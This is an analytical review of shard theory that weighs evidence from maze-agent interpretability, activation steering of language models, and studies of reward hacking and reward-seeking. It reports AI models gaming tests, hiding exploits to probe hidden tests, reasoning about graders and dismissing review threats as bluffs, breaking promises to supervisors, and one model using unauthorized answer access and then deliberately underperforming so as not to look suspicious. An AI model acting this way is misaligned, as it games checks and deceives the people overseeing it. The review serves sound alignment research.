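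In July 2023, a participant in the ARENA training program studied the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels represent a direction of movement. When channel 121 was strongly active in mazes like those in training, the way to the cheese was almost always up. In mazes with cheese elsewhere, strong activity in the channel still sent the agent up about 95% of the time, but usually away from the cheese and towards the corner. Setting the channel to zero in mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%.

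This resembles bidding, in that several components push the agent towards different moves and the final layers combine their outputs. But the components promote directions rather than goals. The same channel pushes the agent towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in another, so by this stage the network does not seem to have separate cheese and corner shards.

A September 2024 study is more favorable to the idea of a contextual drive. It removed all the walls from the maze, so that only position mattered, and trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's activations whether cheese was present. The classifiers were almost perfect at most layers, wherever the agent stood. Yet the cheese changed the agent's movements only when it was nearby, and its effect on the later layers faded once the agent was about four squares away diagonally. The network therefore registers distant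 cheese without acting on it, which is the kind of gap between detecting and seeking that the reader's objection was about. However, a maze without walls is very different from anything in training, and the network does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it.

A master's student at the University of Cape Town later studied an agent with more goals. It had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all three keys, and the strength of their activity indicated which key the agent was seeking. If each goal had its own shard with its own channels, different channels should have responded to different keys. In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the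 time, and it still navigated competently.

So the agent has goals that depend on context but no separate machinery for each. Training may have encouraged this, because the keys always came in the same order and the agent could reuse one routine for all of them. The student also warned that adding a constant pushes the network outside its normal range, so the edit may not change the target in the same way the agent does. Shard theory's 2022 definition does not require shards to occupy different channels, so it is compatible with both this agent and the one with cheese-tracking channels, and neither result tests it severely.

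Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question through behaviour alone. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. Each agent then faced 276 pairings of objects 100 times each, including colours and shapes it had never been trained on. They gave each object a score for each agent, assuming that the agent is more likely to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

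That looks more like one consistent standard than like drives that switch on and off depending on which other objects are present. But each result is an average over 100 mazes, which would hide any tendency to prefer the closer object. The agents also kept pursuing shapes and colours from their first stage of training after the second stage had stopped rewarding them. Shard theory would lead us to expect this, since each stage should leave its own drive behind. Yet Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour without looking inside the networks, using a single function that adds up a value for each colour and shape.

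## Steering language models by adding activation vectors

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner guessed that the same arithmetic would change the values of language models. His *algebraic value-editing conjecture* holds that people can deeply change properties of a model that matter for alignment without retraining it. To make a model nicer, they would run it on text that leads it to be nice and on text that leads it not to be, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs.

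Turner explained the idea with a human example. Suppose someone records a woman's brain activity as she watches television, once with the smell of a doughnut in the room and once without. If the conjecture held for brains, adding the difference between the two recordings to her brain activity at work would make her want doughnuts.

### Forecasts for language models

Turner first gave a 60% probability that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered it to 35% on 4 March because he had failed to find other vectors for the maze agent. On 9 March, after finding the top-right vector and learning of related work, he raised it to 65%. He treated whether the method works well, deeply or reliably as a separate question.

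Whether he was right depends on what counts as a value. When he restated the forecast for readers, he replaced "values" with "decision-making influences", which sets a lower bar. His team had by then tried the method on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and he asked readers to predict what it would report. Three of them gave probabilities of 85%, 90% and 95% that at least one vector would work. None of the three appealed to shard theory. They did less well on particular vectors:

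| Vector for | Readers' forecasts | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 80%, 70%, 70% | Worked |
| Accepting death | 80%, 20%, 70% | Worked in an example |
| Speaking French | 85%, 80%, 95% | Not found after about an hour of trying |
| Telling the truth | 50%, 10%, 25% | Not among its examples |

All three readers thought French was the most likely of the four. The team said it might have missed something simple, so the failure doesn't show that GPT-2 has no such vector.

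### How activation addition works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer uses these lists to compute new numbers, which it adds to the lists. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2-XL, which Turner's team used first, has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers for each token.

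Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, named their method *activation addition*. It starts from two contrasting prompts. The researchers run the model on each and record the activations at the input to some layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second. When the model later reads a user's prompt and reaches that layer with activations h, they replace these with

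h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋).

The coefficient c sets the strength of the effect. The vector is usually added at only the first few tokens of the user's prompt, and the remaining layers run normally.

One example used the contrasting prompts "Love" and "Hate", the sixth layer and a coefficient of 5. GPT-2-XL continued the user's prompt, "I hate you because", with "you're a coward" when unsteered and "you're a wonderful person" when the vector was added.

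Surprisingly, the model still writes sentences when the added vector is much larger than its own activations. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as large as the activations it is added to, and it worked well with a coefficient of 10. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so roughly 10/11 of what the next layer received came from the vector and 1/11 from the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL also tolerates noise well, since a random vector as large as the anger vector made no visible difference to its text at a coefficient of 1.

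The team tested whether adding the vector amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the numbers with which GPT-2-XL first encodes "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer has processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The text got hardly any angrier, so the effect depends on what the first 20 layers compute from the words.

Many vectors failed for no clear reason. "Love" did little unless the team also subtracted something. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case did not, although the two vectors were similar in size. At a coefficient of 100, the wedding vector produced nonsense, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. The team also selected the successes it reported, trying various pairs of prompts until it found good ones and showing the best of three completions for each.

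### What the first measurements showed

With the wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting text about weddings and no worse at predicting other text. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text helped almost as much with wedding text but made predictions of other text about 13% worse. Turner's team admitted that no competent person would write such a prompt, so the comparison shows that steering differs from inserting a word, but not that it beats good prompting.

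To test toxicity and sentiment, Turner and colleagues used two newer models from Meta, OPT and Llama 3, and the vector for "Love" minus "Hate". In the sentiment tests, the model had to continue a film review with the opposite attitude. The last column gives another language model's score for how unnatural the text is.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Unnaturalness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
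| Toxicity of continuations | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9, 13.8 |
| Toxicity of continuations | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3, 6.7 |
| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4, 21.0 |
| Negative review turned positive | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1, 15.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0, 24.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8, 8.6 |

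Steering clearly changes sentiment, but it barely reduces Llama 3's toxicity, and the larger changes come with noticeably worse prose. The team's claim to the best result at turning negative reviews positive is based on its Llama 3 results. On OPT, a rival method called PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time, though its text was about three times as unnatural as the steered text. Prompting was again a weak baseline, turning only 36.5% of OPT's negative reviews positive, fewer than OPT did with no intervention. Meta had not trained OPT to follow instructions.

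The team also tested whether the wedding vector impaired GPT-2-XL's general knowledge. The vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to nearly 30,000 sentences that call for a general fact. The team did not examine its effect on reasoning.

### Averaging over many examples

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. They have different spellings, appear in different phrases and suggest different topics, and all of this goes into the vector. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the problem by averaging over many pairs:

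v = (1/n) · Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ).

Each pair contains one example of a behaviour and one of its opposite, such as a factual answer and a made-up one. Accidental differences tend to cancel out, leaving the difference that the pairs share. Rimsky and colleagues then added or subtracted the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested this method on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, so the model had the kind of reward history that shard theory is about.

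Averaging cannot remove a difference that runs through all the examples. Researchers who edited generated images had run into this problem by 2016, when they made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. Women smiled more often than men in their photographs, so the vector also made faces look less masculine, and they had to balance the numbers of men and women in the two groups to fix it. A vector for honesty could similarly add a formal tone or lengthen answers if the honest examples tended to be more formal or longer.

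In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators automated the choice of examples. Given a description of a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up, a language model writes one set of instructions that call for the trait and another that call for its opposite. The average difference in activations between the two sets is a *persona vector*. The researchers used these vectors to detect when further training was pushing a model towards a trait. Adding the vector during that training reduced how much of the trait the model acquired. This is a practical advance, but a vector built from instructions to act maliciously may capture how the model plays a malicious character, rather than a tendency to act maliciously without being asked.

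In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that steering along them changed the model's behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a quantity closer to decision-making, a model's internal estimate of whether its current approach will achieve its goal. They used made-up records of actions and rewards to find a direction for this estimate in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Activations along the direction distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones and correct code from corrupted code. Steering the model towards the high end made it correct itself less.

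Although an estimate that works for both code and confidence looks more like one common standard than many separate drives, several drives could share it, because it measures progress towards whatever the model is currently trying to do. A person can similarly feel that both her cooking and her tennis are going badly.

### Who should get the credit

Steering vectors predate the work of Turner's team, which acknowledges this in its paper. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to shift a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it generated text. Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022. They kept the weights of a small GPT-2 fixed and made repeated small adjustments to a vector to get the model to produce a particular sentence. They also changed the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting such vectors.

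Turner's team added a quicker way to find a steering vector, which was to subtract one run's activations from another's. This takes seconds and needs no search, so anyone who could run the model could try an idea at once. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, *inference-time intervention*, in 2023. They trained simple classifiers to find the parts of a model that respond differently to true and false statements, then shifted those parts' activations in the direction associated with true statements as the model answered. Later that year, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a wider range of techniques for finding and using such directions.

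The argument over credit began in earnest after May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the bridge, then kept its activation high. Turner returned to his March 2023 post to "claim the points", called himself "extremely prescient" and complained that researchers didn't cite his group's two papers enough. MATS's mentor profile, *Alex Turner*, credits the maze project with introducing the "now-staple technique" of steering vectors.

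Turner has written more modestly elsewhere that he popularized steering vectors and that Subramani and colleagues coined the term, which is the fairer account. He deserves credit for the forecast, since he published it before his group reported any results on language models and when several colleagues he respected were sceptical. But he was only 60% confident, and about six weeks later he thought the method was more likely to fail than work.

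### How reliable steering is

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for making the vectors. Vectors from all seven types moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and often went the wrong way. For example, if the shifts followed a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the vector would move the model in the wrong direction on about 31% of inputs.

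Steering does not work at all for some behaviours. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) shows that success depends mostly on the dataset (the behaviour and the examples that represent it), and that similar datasets were steerable in two different models. Vectors also carried over better to a new kind of prompt if the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This makes steering less useful for safety, because developers most need it to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

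Related methods have the same problem. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a handful of models. The results varied substantially from model to model. On AxBench, a large benchmark for comparing ways of controlling a model, steering methods consistently did worse than prompting and finetuning.

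At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make the company's Gemini models more truthful. Making a vector by simple averaging did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5, so they trained one on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4 points, and finetuning raised it by about 18.

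Then Google updated the model. On the new version, the vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%, and finetuning did at least as well. The team had also believed that the vector made the model better at spotting invented answers, because its score on one part of a second test had risen from 25% to 56%. That gain came from a labelling error that had reversed the correct answers. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with a written instruction. Kurzeja and Turner called the result "largely negative" and ended the project.

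The advantage disappeared because the model had become better at learning from its prompt, not because the vector had become weaker. Steering might still be useful where prompts can't be trusted. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a deceptive model, which might ignore an instruction to be honest but could not so easily ignore a change to its own activations. It also notes that if a model misbehaves only on rare inputs that nobody has found, researchers cannot collect the contrasting examples they need to make a vector.

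Developers already use steering in safety tests. A model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, so researchers try to suppress its representation of being in a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model, describes experiments in which suppressing this representation made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Prompting would work less well, since telling a model that it is not being tested could make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

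In 2026, an informal experiment suggested that this use may not last. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Google's Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl, using a vector made from "owl" minus "hawk". At low strengths the models still answered correctly, and at high strengths they could no longer solve simple coding problems. At strengths in between, the smaller models said owl and could still write code. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

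The experiment used the simplest form of steering and only five coding questions. Its author also suspected that a specific false fact is unusually hard to instil because large models store knowledge across many layers. If so, a vaguer belief, such as whether a conversation is a test, may be easier to change. Commenters objected that better methods might still work as models get larger, and one reported that a method that alters weights rather than activations showed no clear decline in Gemma models of up to 12 billion weights. Still, the readers who answered Turner's 2023 questionnaire had thought it somewhat more likely than not that steering would work better in larger models, and in this test it worked worse.

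### Whether steering supports shard theory

Julian Schulz, who commented on a draft of the GPT-2 work, linked steering to shard theory with roughly this argument. An agent with a single overarching goal would have that goal in every situation, so the goal would be encoded in its weights and changing the activations should not affect it. If the agent has many drives that depend on context, its activations must determine which are active, so an experimenter should be able to switch drives by editing the activations. Turner and colleagues accordingly speculated that activation addition changes a model's current mix of goals and priorities.

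Shard theory makes successful steering likely, but so does the simpler hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. For example, a model would have one direction for love and another for weddings, and adding one of them to the activations would make the text more loving or more about weddings. Turner and colleagues mainly concluded that networks represent concepts this way. Steering is also evidence that the network uses a concept, which a classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations doesn't provide.

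The readers' forecasts limit how much the success of steering can support shard theory. By Bayes' theorem, someone who gave steering an 85% chance of working can multiply their probability for shard theory by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, once it works. That would raise a probability of 50% to 59%, and only if shard theory had guaranteed the result. Turner's forecast of 65% allows a larger rise, from 50% to 77%, but he would have to think that steering was much less likely to work without shards.

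GPT-2-XL is also an odd model to search for shards, because Pope and Turner defined a shard by the reinforcement that formed it and OpenAI trained GPT-2-XL only to predict text. If every correct prediction counted as reinforcement, everything the network knows would be a product of reinforcement, and the definition would no longer distinguish drives from anything else it learned.

Steering can also change things that are not goals. Adding the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus those for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made GPT-2-XL write that people go to the Vatican to see the tower. Researchers have also found directions for quantities that have little to do with a model's goals. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that the later layers of a model contain a fairly good estimate of the score it will give to the correct next word.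 If networks represent so many things as directions, it is not surprising that they represent love and anger that way too.

The objection that Turner's group had edited the maze agent's beliefs rather than its motivation applies here too. One reader raised it about the top-right vector, imagining an agent with a fixed utility function of x + y, plus 10 for finding the cheese, where x and y measure how far right and how far up it gets. If the vector made this agent believe it could reach the extreme top right, it would head there to maximize the same function. The imaginary doughnut vector has the same ambiguity, because the difference between the two recordings is a smell, and a smell can activate an existing desire for doughnuts without strengthening it.

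A drive should also make a model work toward a subject, not just mention it. The wedding-obsessed model that Pope described found indirect ways to bring up weddings. Steered models have mostly been cruder. Turner's team tried to make GPT-2-XL follow every mention of a goose with a special phrase, but got garbled text. They concluded that steering could make the model mention something in the vector but could not yet give it a conditional instruction. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* observes that Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the bridge at inappropriate moments rather than planning its conversations to reach it.

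A commenter there remembered Golden Gate Claude differently, writing that it often tried to talk about something else and sometimes briefly managed to. This could be a sign that other drives were competing with the one Anthropic had turned up, or it could equally be a language model's ordinary tendency to correct itself after an off-topic sentence.

To tell shards from concepts, researchers would have to vary what a model is rewarded for and keep everything else the same. They could take two copies of a pretrained model that answers customers' messages. One would be rewarded for giving refunds to polite customers, and the other for giving them to customers whose parcels were late. Both copies would represent the concept of a refund equally well. The researchers would then look in each copy for an activation direction that raises or lowers its tendency to give refunds.

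If steering works only through the concept of a refund, much the same direction should work in both copies and in the original model. Removing it should make each copy worse at explaining the refund policy as well as less likely to give refunds. If reinforcement has built a shard, removing the right direction from the first copy should stop it from giving refunds to polite customers without making it worse at explaining the policy. In the second copy, the corresponding edit should instead stop refunds to customers with late parcels. Adding the direction in a conversation where the copy would not normally offer a refund should make the copy take the steps a refund requires, such as asking for the order number first, rather than just talk about refunds.

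## What language models trained by reinforcement pursue

By 2025, AI companies were giving language models far more reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. These models are a much better test of Turner's forecast about reward than GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Many of them cheat on such tasks, but whether that counts against the forecast depends on what they are trying to achieve by cheating.

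### Solving the task, passing the tests and seeking reward

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the largest of three numbers and supplies some tests. One test wrongly expects 10 for the numbers 10, 30 and 20. A model that tries to solve the task writes correct code and fails this test. A model that tries to pass the tests adds a line that returns 10 for exactly those numbers, which is reward hacking. A model that seeks reward adds the same line if passing the tests earns reward, but would behave differently if the reward depended on something else.

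| Situation | Tries to solve the task | Tries to pass the tests | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the tests, and one is wrong | Correct code | Adds the special line | Adds the special line |
| Reward depends on a reviewer who dislikes special lines | Correct code | Adds the special line | Correct code |
| The model can edit its recorded reward | Correct code | Adds the special line | Edits the reward |

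Most reports of hacking belong in the top row, where the code does not reveal the motive. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits by accident, with recent language models that reason about how they are evaluated and misbehave on purpose to score well. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. A model could behave this way either to pass tests or to get reward, so the behaviour favours neither explanation. Turner's 2022 claim did not rule out such behaviour.

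### Turner's defence and the replies

People often asked Turner whether all this hacking meant that reward was the optimization target after all. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post saying that some of his predictions had been wrong, but in the essay he published in December 2025 he argued the opposite. He traced the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model earns more reward through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the expected answers. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner thought language models had shown almost only specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

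Turner's main evidence was a 2024 study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. According to Turner, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his 2022 prediction that models would pursue learned proxies rather than reward. But the evidence is weak, because a model might seek reward in its ordinary work without having learned that it can edit the function. Turner acknowledged that researchers had no data on models that choose ordinary actions because those actions maximize reward.

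He also warned against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI from its training data, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

Turner now considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. He noted that pretraining teaches models the concept of reward, and that models have read that clever AIs pursue it and may apply this to themselves. He also thought developers could easily make a model prioritize reward if they tried, but he still predicted that no model would start doing so spontaneously.

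To count against this prediction, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning must, in varied situations, choose more reward over doing the task more than 70% of the time when it can't have both. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This second condition makes the prediction harder to refute than the 2022 one, because a model that openly did whatever its grader liked, at the expense of what its user had asked for, could fit the original definition of a reward optimizer and still not count against the new prediction.

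One commenter thought that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, optimizes for reward "in some very weak sense". In the commenter's view, o3 tries tricks that training never specifically rewarded if they seem to count as solving the task, and its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people want. The commenter did not expect o3 to short-circuit its reward if it could, and described the drive for reward as one shard among several, probably limited to certain kinds of coding.

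Another commenter asked why the distinction mattered, since a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone answered that if models were true reward optimizers, developers should work harder to secure the reward function and worry less about models acquiring unrelated goals. Models that keep learning after release might also have a reward signal to overwrite.

The two behaviours are also hard to tell apart. One reader recalled a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer to show zero, which looked to this reader like tampering with the reward. Another reader considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of it. A forecast about tampering needs a rule for such cases, and Turner's criteria do not include one.

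### Learning to hack from honest answers

If reward strengthens the computations that came before it, a model might learn to hack even when training rewards only honest work. Turner suggested this to two researchers he was mentoring, and they tested it in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, which it did 28% of the time.

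The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They removed two or three hacks that an automated judge had missed, which left 146 answers. Then they trained the model to reproduce these answers, including the reasoning before the code, but left out the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction during training, the model hacked less.

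Hacking probably increased because the honest answers contained a lot of thinking about tests. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. For example, a model that thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those hacks 5% of the time. If training makes it think about the tests in 50% of its answers but hack in only a fifth of those, it hacks 10% of the time.

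A model that already thinks about the tests constantly has less room for such an increase. This fits the results from other models trained on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it.

Turner counted this result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The result does favour learned habits over reward-seeking, and his 2022 view led him to look for it. But a commenter pointed out that the model was trained on text that included the reasoning, so the experiment mainly shows that a model trained to write about tests will do so more often. Turner's claim is about the internal computations that produced an answer, and training could make the same words more likely through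 different computations.

Training on the code alone would have helped to separate these possibilities. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. Another commenter thought that many people could have predicted the result from a description of the experiment, and that Turner's view deserved credit mostly for suggesting the experiment.

### Misconduct beyond the hacked tasks

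In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to reward hack in production training can go on to misbehave in other situations. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that such a model comes to treat its grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. That explains why it would cheat on a new test, but not misconduct that no grader would reward, which fits better with a broader disposition that training reinforced along with the hacking. Such misconduct slightly favours learned drives over a pure interest in reward, and is compatible with the 2022 claim.

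*Inoculation prompting*, a partial remedy, supports the same reading. Developers change the instructions during training so that they permit whatever the reward encourages. The model can then earn the same reward by the same hack, but it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. One would expect this on Turner's view, since the reward now reinforces following instructions instead of defying them. If only the reward mattered, changing the instructions should make no difference. The remedy is unreliable, though, and Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

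Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on an unfinished version of o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they found no misaligned behaviour. The model had rarely succeeded in hacking its tasks during the part of training they examined, so this is not a failed replication.

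### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya mainly studied *metagaming*, their term for a model's reasoning about how someone will score or monitor it, beyond anything the task tells it. They compared *checkpoints*, copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In tests of conduct, the share of answers in which the model noted that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included tests of that kind. Metagaming as a whole increased in tests of both conduct and ability. Longer reasoning was not the cause, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

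In one test, the model gave private answers about its plans and then had to send a copy to a safety board that could deny it an upgrade. It considered whether to change the copy and wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation." As training went on, it reasoned about more and more things the test might reward, but it was no more likely to misbehave at the end than at the beginning.

The effect of the later training, including safety training, varied a great deal between tests.

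| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misconduct before | Misconduct in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Record honest figures in a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answer as well as it can, although a high score blocks its release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The log figures could mean that o3 had become honest or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not claim to know which.

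These results undermine a part of Turner's original argument that he had already withdrawn, the claim that models would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. The results are only slight evidence that models seek reward, because a model can think about its grader without aiming for the grader's approval. The counts also depend on an automated judge's reading of some very muddled reasoning, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

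*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an experiment in which the user's instructions conflicted with what the grader appeared to reward. The prompt told o3 what kind of number to output, while a hint implied that an odd number would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released model. It did so even when the researchers had encoded the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language. It followed the hint less often, but did not stop, when told that doing so would be misaligned or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases, the model concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

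This behaviour is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than hard-coding is, because the model abandoned its assigned task. Under the 2022 forecast, reward-seeking was unlikely to be a model's main aim but could be one of several drives. However, the reward existed only as a remark in the prompt, and a model might take such an odd remark as a puzzle it is meant to solve.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

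Højmark and colleagues, who also work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by keeping the hint out of the prompt. They wrote thousands of fictitious articles, memos and transcripts describing what OpenAI's automatic grader rewards and what someone else prefers, then trained o3 checkpoints on them. For example, one copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples of this to imitate.

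If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure of whose preference the model follows is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(users prefer single), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. Comparing the two copies matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, as happened in early trials.

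They tested three such choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictitious European law. This required 36 trained copies for each of four checkpoints. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during o3's training, whichever authority the grader was paired against. When the grader was not involved, the results changed comparatively little, so the model had not merely become more responsive to the documents. The growth was clear in two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, and smaller or uncertain in the other two.

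They also used the method to study honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete its coding task. The last column shows the formula applied to the rates of broken promises.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished | Δ |
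|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise almost as often before it saw any documents, but it became honest once the documents led it to believe that honesty earned the reward. A fixed drive to finish tasks cannot explain the 9%, and a fixed drive to please OpenAI's leaders fits neither figure. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

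To check the method, the researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four tests the copy trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers attributed this to that copy's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

They then examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to rewrite the test files. Beliefs about the grader shifted one choice of coding style by 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention rewriting tests, and a model that pursued only passing tests would have no reason to change its style.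 Learning to rewrite tests had evidently made these models more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

This is the best evidence for reward-seeking in language models, but it falls short of what Turner would need to see, because none of the models tried to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, which leaves open whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal. They also studied only one training run in detail, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints had not yet undergone safety training. The results are compatible with Turner's 2022 forecast as a whole, since he thought it more likely than not that agents would care about reward at least a little. But they make his 2–5% estimate that reward would be the main basis of their decisions look too low for models at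 this stage of training.

They are less of a problem for the claim that agents have many drives. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context, and suggest that a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler ways of pleasing people in conversation. In shard theory's terms, this could be a grader-pleasing shard that is active mainly in coding. The theory then needs to explain when such a shard will form and how strong it will become.

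Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 often represented a grader in its activations without mentioning one, according to their report, quoted in a comment under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the LessWrong summary of the study. Usually this seemed to be only a background belief that someone would grade the work, but sometimes the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. Steering against the representation lowered the model's reward and made it less likely to do certain things that graders encourage. These were mostly habits of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious misconduct as a result. The experiment shows that awareness of a grader influences behaviour but, like the experiments on the maze agent's cheese channels, it does not separate a belief from the desire that uses it.

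An episode with an early version of Claude Mythos is harder to classify. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that only maximized its score would have submitted the perfect answers. An agent that expected a penalty for being caught might have submitted the worse solution, but so might one that wanted to avoid detection for other reasons. The episode therefore favours neither proxies nor reward-seeking as an explanation, and the 2022 claim did not rule it out.

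### Which motives training selects for

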